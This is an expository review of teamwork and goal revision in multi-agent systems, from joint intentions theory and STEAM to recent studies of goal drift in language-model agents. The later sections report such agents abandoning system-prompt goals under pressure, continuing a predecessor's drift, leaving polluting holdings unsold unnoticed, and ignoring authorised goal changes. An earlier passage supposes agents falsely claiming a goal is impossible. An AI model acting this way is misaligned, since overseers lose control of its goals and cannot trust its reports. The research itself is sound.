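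The theory has more trouble with a change of weights, because it treats an agent as either having a goal or not having it. A picker whose weight on speed has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 still wants orders to arrive quickly and unbroken. It hasn't dropped the goal, so it doesn't have to report anything, even though the packer is about to receive 100 items an hour in a heap. To prevent this, the team would have to commit to something more specific, such as delivering 60 items an hour to the packer with the fragile ones kept apart.

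### Commitments and conventions

Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who built some of the first systems based on joint intentions, distinguished commitments from conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a set of rules for when an agent should reconsider its commitments and whom it must tell if they change. Two teams can make the same commitment under different conventions. One team might let members reconsider only when the goal becomes impossible. The other might also let them reconsider at a weekly review, as long as they notify everyone who depends on them.

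According to Tambe, Jennings's "joint responsibility" framework gives a team one joint commitment to its goal and another to a common plan, because dropping the goal calls for different actions than dropping the plan. This matches the distinction between goal revision and replanning. Jennings implemented the framework in GRATE\*, a system for managing electricity transportation that appears to have used a team of three agents. One of them, the organiser, noticed when joint action was needed and secured the others' commitment. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first appeared in 2002) reports that in Jennings's 1995 experiments, his agents wasted less effort than agents using competing methods.

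### The commander that flew home alone

Tambe developed STEAM in response to failures in simulated military exercises in 1995 and 1996. Each helicopter in a company of up to eight had its own pilot agent, and the programmers had written specific coordination plans for the situations they expected. In one run, the commander broke off an engagement and returned to base, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a needless detour around it.

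Most of the nine failures that Tambe lists involved facts or orders that had not reached everyone. The commander came closest to dropping a shared goal without notice, but the problem was that it didn't tell the others, not that its values had changed. Adding a special-case plan after each failure didn't scale, so Tambe gave the agents general rules about teamwork.

To start a joint activity in STEAM, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the team hasn't committed within a time limit. The other members reply in turn, and the activity begins only when all have confirmed. Members can't negotiate, so one that disagrees conforms to the leader's choice.

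Each agent also keeps two records, one of its own beliefs and one of what it thinks the team mutually believes. It can end a joint activity only by changing the team record. If it privately learns that the activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant, and the team record doesn't show this, it considers broadcasting what it learned. Under this rule, the commander would have had to tell its company that the engagement was over.

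STEAM also controls how agents change roles. Its designers specify whether an activity needs every member's contribution or only one member's, and which members depend on others. If a scout is lost, another agent or subteam can volunteer to replace it, but must first check that its own role isn't critical to the team. The volunteer then announces the switch before deleting its old commitments.

### When is a message worth its cost?

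Announcing every start and finish would take a lot of messages, and a radio message can give away a helicopter's position. Tambe points out that joint intentions theory requires agents to seek mutual belief but doesn't require them to send messages. For example, nobody needs to report that an enemy tank has exploded if everyone saw it.

STEAM sends a message when τ × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>. Here τ is the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the team's loss from the resulting miscoordination, and *C*<sub>c</sub> is its loss from sending the message. Suppose a message about a cancelled order takes two minutes of the warehouse team's time, and packing the order by mistake would waste 40 minutes. The picker should send the message if there is more than a 5% chance that the packer hasn't heard about the cancellation.

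If the agent isn't sure that the activity should end, it must also consider the harm of a false alarm. Suppose the picker thinks there is a 20% chance that the order has been cancelled, and a 50% chance that the packer wouldn't know. Staying silent would waste an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 40, or four minutes. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, announcing the cancellation would use an expected 2 + 0.8 × 5, or six minutes, so the picker shouldn't announce it. STEAM also lets an agent warn that the activity is under threat, which brings less benefit but has no false-alarm penalty. These numbers only illustrate the rule, because STEAM used rough estimates of low, medium and high.

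Tambe compared this "balanced" approach with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that communicated only when the stakes were high. With four helicopters in six conditions, the balanced and cautious teams always completed the mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced one. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions.

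In a second simulation, with transport helicopters, the reckless team managed with only one or two messages until Tambe made the transports arrive late. All 283 of STEAM's rules carried over to this simulation, but an early version for simulated soccer used only 38% of them.

These were rule-based programs whose designers had written down every joint activity and the facts that would end it. STEAM could in principle have handled a change of priorities if a designer had listed it as another reason to end an activity. The agent would still have had to notice the change, but the rule would then usually have favoured telling the team, because teammates can't see an agent's weights and τ would therefore be high.

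### How good are these rules?

Pynadath and Tambe built a mathematical model to measure how much teams lose by following such rules. The model specifies the possible states of the world, what each agent can do and observe, what messages it can send, the penalty for sending each one, and a reward that the whole team shares. A rule's value is the total reward the team can expect from following it.

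When agents have only partial information and sending messages carries a penalty, finding the best rules is NEXP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If messages carry no penalty, the agents should share everything they observe, and the problem is then no harder in general than planning for a single agent with partial information.

Pynadath and Tambe's test involved an armed escort helicopter and a transport, with an enemy radar somewhere on their route. The transport had to fly low and slowly until it knew that the escort had destroyed the radar. Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty for sending a message and the transport's ability to see the destruction, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then compared several rules with a "locally optimal" one, in which the escort destroys the radar and then works through all the possible consequences before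 deciding whether to report it.

| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always report (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

On average, always reporting was no better than never reporting. Always reporting did worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport could probably see for itself. STEAM did better than either, but in any given setting it always reported or never did. The locally optimal rule could take account of how far the transport still had to fly, since a report is worth more early in the journey. In many settings, this rule sometimes left the transport uninformed, so seeking mutual belief every time was not the best policy.

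The best rule overall did slightly better. It had the escort wait one step when the transport had a good chance of seeing the destruction, then send a message only if the transport was still flying slowly.

This test concerned reports that a goal has been achieved. All agents had the same reward throughout, and every message arrived instantly and correctly. The figures therefore don't show how well any of the rules would work if an agent changed its goal.

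### Watching teammates

The escort's method of watching before speaking can also reveal disagreements that nobody has reported. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2000) describes a simulated team of two attack helicopters and a scout. Both attackers should have landed at a set point while the scout flew on, but one attacker's sensors failed to detect the landing point, so it followed the scout. None of the agents noticed the problem, but human observers quickly did because only one attacker had landed.

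Kaminka and Tambe had agents infer their teammates' plans from their movements. The same movement can often fit several plans. For example, a helicopter that lands may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order to halt. If the observer assumes the interpretation in which teammates agree most, it raises no false alarms but misses some disagreements. If it assumes the one in which they agree least, it catches every disagreement but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe prove both results for teams that carry out every team plan together, provided the plans the observer considers always include the true one.

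In tests of all eight combinations of agents that could miss the landing point, six combinations left the team in disagreement. An attacker using the interpretation with the most agreement detected four of the six. The scout detected all six, because it could tell from the attackers' behaviour that they were not following its own plan. More generally, if at least one member acts visibly differently under every pair of team plans, and everyone watches these members, at least one agent will detect each disagreement, with no false alarms.

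In simulated soccer, Kaminka and Tambe measured how long players took to agree again after one of them switched plans. In a game of 6,000 time steps, the defenders of their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 steps without messages and 6.8 with them. The 1998 team's defenders, who had a better view of the field, took 13.0 steps without messages and 4.0 with them. Good observation therefore made up for much, but not all, of the lost communication.

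This method detects differences in plans, so it misses any change of weight that doesn't yet affect behaviour. It also misses a change that all the agents make together, because they still look coordinated. When all three helicopters missed the landing point and flew on together, the method correctly raised no alarm, because they agreed with one another. An observer would need to compare the team's behaviour with the authoritative objective to notice that kind of failure.

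### Mutual belief over unreliable channels

Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. The coordinated attack problem shows why this is a strong assumption. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, who may be captured. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

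No number of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if any message might be lost. If some exchange could, there would be a shortest one. Whoever sends its last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, since otherwise the sender would attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest. The same argument applies to agents that want to stop a joint activity at exactly the same moment.

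In practice, teams settle for something close to mutual belief. An agent can send the same message several times. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three copies is one in a thousand. STEAM's leader repeats its request when it gets no answer, though Tambe leaves unreliable channels in general to future work. Levesque and colleagues suggest including an expiry date in *q*, so that agents with synchronised clocks can end the commitment without a message. A team can also choose a safe default, such as using thick padding on any day when the packer hasn't heard from the picker.

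Confirmation also takes time. In STEAM's starting procedure, a team of ten needs at least ten messages, and the situation may change again while they are being sent. A confirmation may also show only that an agent has received the news, so Kim and colleagues treated adopting a new objective as a separate step in their 2026 experiment.

### Agents that leave dishonestly or say nothing

Joint intentions theory also assumes that agents are sincere. An agent that has lost interest in a goal can't drop it for that reason, but it can drop it by falsely claiming that the goal is impossible. Levesque and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their comparison with contracts, where a party must be able to show the other that it has delivered. A team could ask for evidence before accepting that a goal is finished or impossible. For example, the picker that reports an item out of stock could send a photograph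 of the empty shelf.

An agent may also stop without telling its teammates. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) propose how a partner should respond, using the example of a museum robot that guides visitors. If a visitor stops following, the robot should first stop and look back, so that the visitor realises it expected them to follow, then approach and ask whether everything is all right. If the robot has gone too fast, it should apologise and slow down. They had not yet implemented the proposal, but it addresses what teammates should do when someone neglects a duty to inform, which the duty itself leaves open.

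Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) represent silence formally in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*. They draw an agent's own commitment as a point, a commitment between two agents as a line, and one among three as a filled triangle. A group is jointly committed to something if all its members are present in the current arrangement and that thing holds in every arrangement that shares their points.

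In one of the paper's examples, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If Carla declines, she has a commitment not to come. If she doesn't reply, she has no commitment either way, and the model leaves her out. The three might also talk only in pairs, with each pair agreeing to come. The model then has a line for each pair but no filled triangle for all three, which means that each pair has a commitment but the group doesn't.

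In the warehouse, a packer that announces it will no longer pad boxes has committed to not padding them, and its teammates can plan around that. If it leaves silently, the commitment among all three agents ends, but the picker and the shipper can still be committed to each other and to their own parts of the job, though not to anything that involves the packer.

A second part of the logic adds actions by which agents make, withdraw or change commitments. After each action, the model keeps only the arrangements that are compatible with the new commitments. The logic can therefore represent changes that Levesque and colleagues' definition doesn't allow, such as a member withdrawing from a goal that is still possible. However, Cignarale and Rincon Galeana intend commitments to be explicit and known to the agents from earlier communication. An agent whose goal has drifted hasn't communicated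 the change, so its teammates would have no reason to update their beliefs about the team.

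## Is it enough for agents to know one another's goals?

Several of the failures described so far happened because agents couldn't see one another's goals. The three agents that gave up on their team task still had weights of 0.5, and all of them would have joined if they could have seen the others' weights. A natural proposal, then, is to let agents change their goals freely as long as everyone can see the changes.

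Knowing one another's goals isn't always enough for agents to coordinate. If the picker wants to share a bench with the packer and the packer wants to work at a different one, no arrangement is stable, even when each knows the other's weights exactly. But these two agents want opposite things, so a fairer test of the proposal is whether this knowledge is enough for agents that gain from working together.

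### Two agents and six landmarks

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2022) studies reinforcement-learning agents that set their own goals. Two agents move around a simulated room with six landmarks on its walls. Six of the goals are single goals, which one agent can achieve alone by reaching a particular landmark. The other 15 are cooperative goals, which need an agent at each of two landmarks.

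At the start of each episode, or round of play, each agent picks one of these 21 goals at random without seeing its partner's choice. It earns 0.5 for achieving a single goal and 1 for a cooperative one, and it learns only from its own rewards. The experiment shows how these independent choices affect what a pair learns to do together. Because agents change goals only between episodes, it doesn't show what happens when one abandons a goal partway through an episode.

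The agents are equally likely to draw any of 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of goals. They have the same cooperative goal in only 15 of these, or 3.4%. Different goals can also be compatible. Two single goals never clash, and a cooperative goal fits with a single goal for either of its landmarks. With these included, the agents can satisfy both goals at once in 111 combinations, about a quarter. In the rest, at least one agent will usually go without a reward, because its partner has no reason to help.

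After training, Nisioti and colleagues tested each pair by giving both agents the same goal. For comparison, they also trained pairs whose choices they overrode in some or all episodes.

| How the agents got their goals in training | Reward in the test | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Each chose independently | 0.828 | 0.72 |
| Both received the same goal in half the episodes | 0.913 | 0.81 |
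| Both received the same goal in every episode | 0.917 | 0.92 |

The independent pairs did worse mainly on cooperative goals, and they also took longer to finish. This was because of what they had failed to learn before the test. Conflicting goals can't explain it, since both agents had the same goal during the test.

Overriding half of the agents' goal choices raised the chance that they practised the same cooperative goal from 3.4% to about 37%, and brought nearly the full benefit. Agents may therefore be able to choose their own goals much of the time, as long as they share one often enough.

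Two agents with the same cooperative goal still have to settle who goes to which of its two landmarks. The specialisation score measures how consistently an agent goes to the same landmark, from 0.5 (no preference) to 1 (always the same one). Pairs that had always shared a goal mostly divided the landmarks through fixed habits, just as standing roles solved the duplicated glass checks.

### When each agent can see both goals

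The independent agents might have learned poorly because an agent that earned nothing couldn't tell whether it had played badly or its partner was pursuing a different goal. Another possible reason is that so few episodes gave the pair a chance to succeed together.

To find out which mattered more, Nisioti and colleagues trained pairs that still chose their goals independently but could see both. These agents learned to expect little reward when their goals were incompatible and to exploit each other's habits. For example, if an agent that wanted landmarks 1 and 3 usually went to landmark 1, a partner that wanted 1 and 2 could go to 2 and earn its reward. Yet in the test they did no better than agents that had never seen their partner's goal.

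Nisioti and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the large number of infeasible episodes. An agent could recognise that its goal was out of reach but had to keep it until the next episode. Results from a smaller room with three landmarks support this explanation. Agents there could satisfy both goals at once in 24 of 36 combinations, and independent pairs eventually performed as well as pairs that always shared a goal.

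Part of the shortfall may come from a harder learning problem, since an agent that acts on two goals has more to learn than one that acts only on its own. In another version, each agent acted only on its own goal, but training used information about both agents to evaluate their play. These pairs did slightly better, and a follow-up test traced the difference to whether agents had to act on both goals. They still didn't match the pairs that shared goals, which suggests that infeasible episodes also held them back.

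Choosing goals at random is the least realistic part of the experiment, since a real agent would usually have reasons for its choice. Nisioti and colleagues also tried agents that favoured goals on which their success rate was rising or falling. This didn't help. An agent's success at a cooperative goal depends on what its partner is pursuing, so the success rates were too noisy to guide the choice. Agents that reason from the same information might match more often than 3.4% of the time, but the experiment doesn't test this.

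### The goal-coordination game

Nisioti and colleagues found a remedy that needs no central authority to assign goals. In their goal-coordination game, the agents exchange one message before each episode:

1. One agent, chosen at random, becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower.
2. The leader picks a goal. It has a table with a row for each goal and a column for each of 30 possible messages, and each cell holds the reward it expects from that combination. It sends a message from the goal's row, favouring those with higher expected rewards.
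3. The follower finds the message's column in its own table and picks a goal in the same way.
4. Both pursue their goals. After a batch of episodes, each agent moves every cell it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it earned with that combination.

For example, if a cell is at 0.4 and the average reward was 1, the cell rises to 0.46. All cells start at zero, so the messages mean nothing at first. Suppose the leader happens to send message 7 when it wants the red and blue landmarks, and the follower happens to choose the same goal. If they succeed, both agents become more likely to connect message 7 with that goal, and the message gradually gains a meaning.

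Pairs that played this game were slow at first because they had to learn the messages and the tasks at the same time. By the end they scored 0.914, almost the same as pairs that had always received a shared goal. The follower had less reliable information than agents that could see both goals, but it got that information before choosing its own goal. The agents that saw both goals could use theirs only to decide how to act.

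The two goals didn't have to be identical either. When Nisioti and colleagues cut the reward for single goals to 0.25, some followers responded to a leader's single goal by choosing a cooperative goal that included the same landmark. The follower then earned 1 instead of 0.25, and the leader still earned 0.25. In their analogy, if your housemate says they are buying pasta, you might buy the sauce.

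The game can also fail when there are too few messages. With only 21, one for each goal, an early misunderstanding could use up a message that another goal needed, leaving at least two goals misaligned until training ended. Thirty messages left room to correct such errors.

The game has been tested only with two agents and a fixed list of goals. If three agents chose independently from the 21 goals, they would all pick the same cooperative goal only 0.16% of the time, so larger groups might need such a game even more. But Nisioti and colleagues expect that agents in larger groups would also need memory and would have to base their actions on the messages as well as on their goals.

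### Working out that a partner's goal has changed

Agents don't always announce their goals, but inferring them from behaviour is a useful substitute for being told. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* measures how much this helps in a fruit-collecting game where the partner may want different fruit. Training the agent to predict its partner's actions raised its reward by 5.5% when it saw a clear signal of its partner's goals, 95% when the signal was very noisy and 143% when there was no signal.

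Even with a clear signal, agents sometimes made poor decisions. In a simpler game from the same paper, an agent could go to a corner that gave a reward of 1 if its partner came too, or to the centre, which gave 0.2 to an agent on its own. When the partner wanted none of the same corners, agents trained with each learning method still sometimes went to a corner. An agent trained with a standard method correctly went to the centre less than 30% of the time. The partners in both games had different goals from the start and kept them throughout each episode.

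An observer that assumes an agent's goal is fixed will be slow to notice a change. Suppose the packer initially thinks the picker is equally likely to be aiming for care or speed. Each movement, careful or fast, is four times as likely under the matching goal as under the other. After 20 careful movements, the odds are 4^20 to 1, or about a trillion to one, in favour of care. If the picker then switches to speed, the packer needs to see 20 fast movements just to return to even odds.

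*Agents and Devices* (2018) uses a method that avoids this problem. At each step *t*, the observer assigns a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to the goal having just changed. After 20 careful movements, the packer would still give about a 5% chance that the picker switches goals next. Two fast movements would then make speed the more likely goal, and a third would raise its probability above 80%.

The allowance shrinks over time, so the packer would become less alert to changes in a long-standing partner. After 1,000 careful movements, it would need to see about five fast ones before favouring speed.

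Adapting to the change takes further time. *CooT* (2025) trained an agent to play Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, and then abruptly replaced its partner with one that had different preferences, such as disliking standing still or avoiding picking up dishes. To the agent, this is much like its partner's priority weights changing. The agent took an average of 3.67 games, and at most six, to play as well with the new partner as it would have without the switch. That is fast for a learning agent, but too slow for a team that has to finish its current job.

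### Correct beliefs, wrong actions

Language-model agents can also fail by predicting their partner correctly but not acting on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move.

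One model, Mixtral, predicted its partner's move correctly about 97% of the time. If it had always chosen the best reply to its prediction, it would have finished 0.05 points per round below a perfect player, but it finished 0.54 points below. A model from the Llama 2 family predicted equally well but finished 0.97 points below, about the same as random play.

The gap remained even when the models didn't have to predict anything. Riemer and colleagues told a Llama 3 model what its partner's next move would be, but the model still finished 0.24 points per round below a perfect player. A simple learning program that had to learn the partner's habit on its own finished only 0.08 points below. The model also did worse than the program in a game where both players gain by making the same choice.

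These were older open models, and a reasoning model did about as well as the simple program against partners that never changed their move, but was less consistent with partners that responded to its play. Newer models still have trouble using what they know in harder settings. On the harder tasks in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), seven frontier models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about their teammates' knowledge, but none completed any task in all three attempts.

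### Interrupting a plan that no longer fits

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) studies this problem in a version of Overcooked where the cooks make burritos. Each agent carries out "skills" that take many steps, such as boiling rice or washing plates. An agent may notice that its partner has started on the rice but keep boiling rice itself, because it chose that skill when its partner was doing something else.

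Goel and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the share of decisions in which an agent has correctly identified its partner's skill but starts or continues a skill that doesn't complement it. A fixed table lists which skills complement each other. For example, if one cook is preparing the meat, the other can complement that by preparing rice, handling the plates or assembling burritos.

Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, keeps a probability for each skill its partner might be using. It updates these probabilities by estimating how likely the partner's latest movements would be under each skill, using its own way of carrying out that skill as a guide. It also gives some weight to skills the partner has used before.

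The agent interrupts its own work only when the partner's recent movements contradict its current best guess of the partner's skill, meaning that their combined probability would be below 0.04 if the guess were right. For instance, three movements that each had a 30% chance under the guessed skill would have a combined probability of 0.027, which is low enough. The agent must also have held the guess for at least three updates with at least 65% confidence, and must not have interrupted itself in the last six steps. It checks for a contradiction before it updates its guess, because the movements might fit the new guess and the agent would then miss the change.

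When these conditions hold, the agent stops and uses a language model to choose a new skill. Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, an existing language-model agent that usually finishes its current skill before planning again.

| Kitchen | Agent | Partner's skill identified correctly | Belief-action gap | Same skill as partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 20% | 15% |
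| Open | ProAgent | 78% | 41% | 30% |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 71% | 28% | 23% |
| Ring | ProAgent | 71% | 38% | 30% |
| Forced coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 61% | 42% | 37% |
| Forced coordination | ProAgent | 60% | 47% | 41% |

The two agents were almost equally good at identifying what their partner was doing, so better knowledge can't explain the difference. In the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent also chose a complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction 66% of the time, compared with 39% for ProAgent.

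Goel and colleagues then tested the effects of knowing and interrupting separately. In the open kitchen, with partners that specialised in plates and washing, an agent with neither feature scored 1,080. Telling the language model what the partner was probably doing raised the score to 1,190. Using the same information only to interrupt the agent raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533.

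The effect of interruptions on rewards is less certain than their effect on the belief-action gap. Adding interruptions to an agent that already had the information reliably narrowed the gap in five of seven comparisons but reliably raised rewards in only two, and scores varied widely between games. In the forced-coordination kitchen, where the cooks depend heavily on each other, language-model agents scored close to zero with or without interruptions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning still outscored BayesBeliefAgent in most settings, so the language model's planning was also a weakness.

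Replanning only on a contradiction mainly saves effort. In the same open kitchen, an agent that reconsidered at regular intervals scored 1,490, but it replanned 43 times per game, compared with twice for BayesBeliefAgent. In a few other settings, agents that replanned frequently scored somewhat higher. Teams may therefore not need such a selective rule when replanning takes little effort, but in a warehouse, each interruption could leave a box half-packed.

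The partners in these games changed skills while everyone kept the same goal of making burritos, so the results are about replanning, not goal revision. A partner with a new goal might be harder to handle, because the agent would have to judge whether the two goals were still compatible before looking for a complementary skill.

### Traces of the old goal

An agent that knows about a new goal may still carry over parts of the old one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single agent and a user who adds, replaces and withdraws requirements during a conversation. The agent scored 0.367 on the final version of the task. Giving it the exact final requirements along with the conversation raised its score to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 it scored when it saw only the final version.

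The length of the conversation explains little of this, since equally long conversations without any revisions scored 0.734. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a withdrawn requirement can survive in the plans and conclusions that the agent has already drawn from it. They built a tool that removes these along with the requirement itself, which raised the original score to 0.467 without access to the exact final requirements. (They call the problem "intent drift", but it is nearly the opposite of goal drift, because the agent stays too close to a goal that has been replaced.)

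If the packer in the warehouse knows that the picker now puts more weight on speed, it can switch to thicker padding. This helps only if the packer switches before it finishes its current boxes and drops any plans that relied on fragile items arriving separately. Thicker padding would save some wine glasses, but items would still arrive faster than the packer could handle them, so the backlog would keep growing. Knowing the picker's goal can't fix that unless one of them also changes its goal. The picker should therefore tell the packer before putting more weight on speed, while they can still agree on a pace both can keep.

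## Do language-model agents change their goals without being told to?

Tests on single agents show that language-model agents can drift from their goals, though mostly under pressure from their surroundings. Models from 2025 resist such pressure much better than those from 2024, but many will continue a drift that another agent began. Conversely, when a user legitimately changes a goal, agents often keep pursuing parts of the old one.

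### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before anything else, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each stock suited only one goal, so the agent couldn't serve both with the same money.

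In one experiment, the agent faced 30 simulated quarters of pressure towards the other goal. It read news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no message directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was how much pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. For example, if the share was 80% without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2.

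When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, nearly eliminated the drift.

A second experiment tested whether a temporary goal could replace the agent's original one. The agent first had to maximise profits, then return to minimising emissions once the fund reached a certain size, which it had to notice for itself. By then the fund was full of profitable but polluting stocks, so Arike and colleagues added a score for inaction, which measured how much of the fund remained in those stocks after ten more quarters.

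Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, even with the firmer prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 18,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. But with added pressure and after 64 quarters (about 90,000 tokens), it left so many of the old stocks unsold that it scored 0.72 for inaction, which a teammate watching only its purchases would have missed.

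### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal.

Menon and colleagues then gave each of these models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked the model to manage the fund for ten more quarters. The system prompt still set the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return the fund to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

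The models had similar trouble when they inherited a history in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters. Most invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters.

These results matter for teams because agents often hand over a task along with a record of the work so far. An agent that is dependable when it starts from scratch may treat a predecessor's drift as the normal way to do the job. For example, if the warehouse owner replaces the picker's model in the middle of a shift, the new one may read hours of records of rough handling and carry on in the same way. Menon and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor what agents read when several of them work on a long task. (Whether goals also spread between agents working side by side is a separate question.)

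The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to rank them by medical need instead. Every newer model except Qwen3 largely recovered after inheriting a history of drift under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Recovery may also be easier because an agent can re-rank a queue at any time, without first having to sell old stocks as it would in a fund.

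A short test of whose orders an agent follows is a poor guide to whether it will keep its goal over a long task. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents that follow the instruction hierarchy, under which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, also resist drift. They set the profit goal in the system prompt and then had the user ask for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, which resisted drift well, followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it drifted easily in other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen3 did.

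### Serving a goal that has been replaced

Resistance to pressure is useful only if an agent still changes its goal when an authorized person tells it to. Menon and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The agents received no message about the change, so those that kept their old goal may not have noticed it.

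*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) studies goal changes that users often announce. Its 315 customer-service tasks cover banking, airlines and retail. A simulated user with one of five personalities works through a list of goals, such as unlocking a bank card and then disputing a charge. Rana and colleagues counted an agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the user to a human.

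On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with its previous plan for several turns. An agent can acknowledge a new goal without achieving it, and Claude had a higher overall task score than GPT-4o, at 69.9% against 59.5%, despite its lower recovery rate. These are older models, and many of the changes only add a new request without making the earlier one wrong.

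*DynaRev*, the set of web tasks in which users add or replace requirements, tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues delivered each revision when the agent reached a particular stage, such as seeing the first list of flights, so that every agent received it at a comparable point. Across the five models, the agents' next few actions suited the revised goal in 66.8% to 69.4% of cases.

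A suitable first reaction was only weakly related to the final result. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 68% of a revision's requirements after a suitable reaction and 63% after an unsuitable one. One agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still chose the more expensive one.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of handling a revision, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They scored each by the average share of requirements that the agent satisfied.

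| What happens when a revision arrives | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent simply continues | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| It continues with all its instructions rewritten as one current goal | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| It loses its history but keeps the browser as it was | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| It loses its history and gets rewritten instructions | 0.663 | 52.8 |
| It loses its history and starts again in a fresh browser | 0.586 | 59.7 |
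| It starts again in a fresh browser with rewritten instructions | 0.525 | 61.5 |

Rewriting the instructions worked best when the agent kept its progress. Starting again threw away useful work, and some agents ran out of steps while repeating it.

*When Users Change Their Minds*, by a different group led by a Zhang, also tested eight models on conversations with outdated requirements. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change how the task was graded. The models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they saw only the final version, but 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most outdated requirements.

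Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help. The score was 0.354 with one summarising tool and 0.392 with another, compared with 0.367 without either. A summary can contain both an old requirement and its replacement, so the agent has to work out which one still applies. In a separate test where agents used tools, a 0.103 drop in score disappeared when the user restated the complete final goal at the end. A message that revises the goal should therefore state the whole current goal, not just what has changed.

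### What causes the drift?

One possible cause is that the original goal gets lost when the context (the text a model can see while it works) is long. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the context the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone explains little of it, as with the conversations about changing requirements.

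A more likely cause is that agents imitate their own past actions. When Arike and colleagues erased the agent's history but left its portfolio intact, lengthening the profit phase stopped increasing drift. In another test, they replaced the agent's past responses with random text, and drift scores rose with the number of random responses. When models continued each other's histories, GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than after its own, and Claude drifted more after GPT-4o mini's. Many of these comparisons were not statistically significant, but the later results on inherited drift support the same explanation.

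Imitation may matter less when a user revises a web task. Erasing DeepSeek's history barely changed its score on these tasks, but it also removed information the agent had gathered, and that loss could have hidden a benefit of the erasure.

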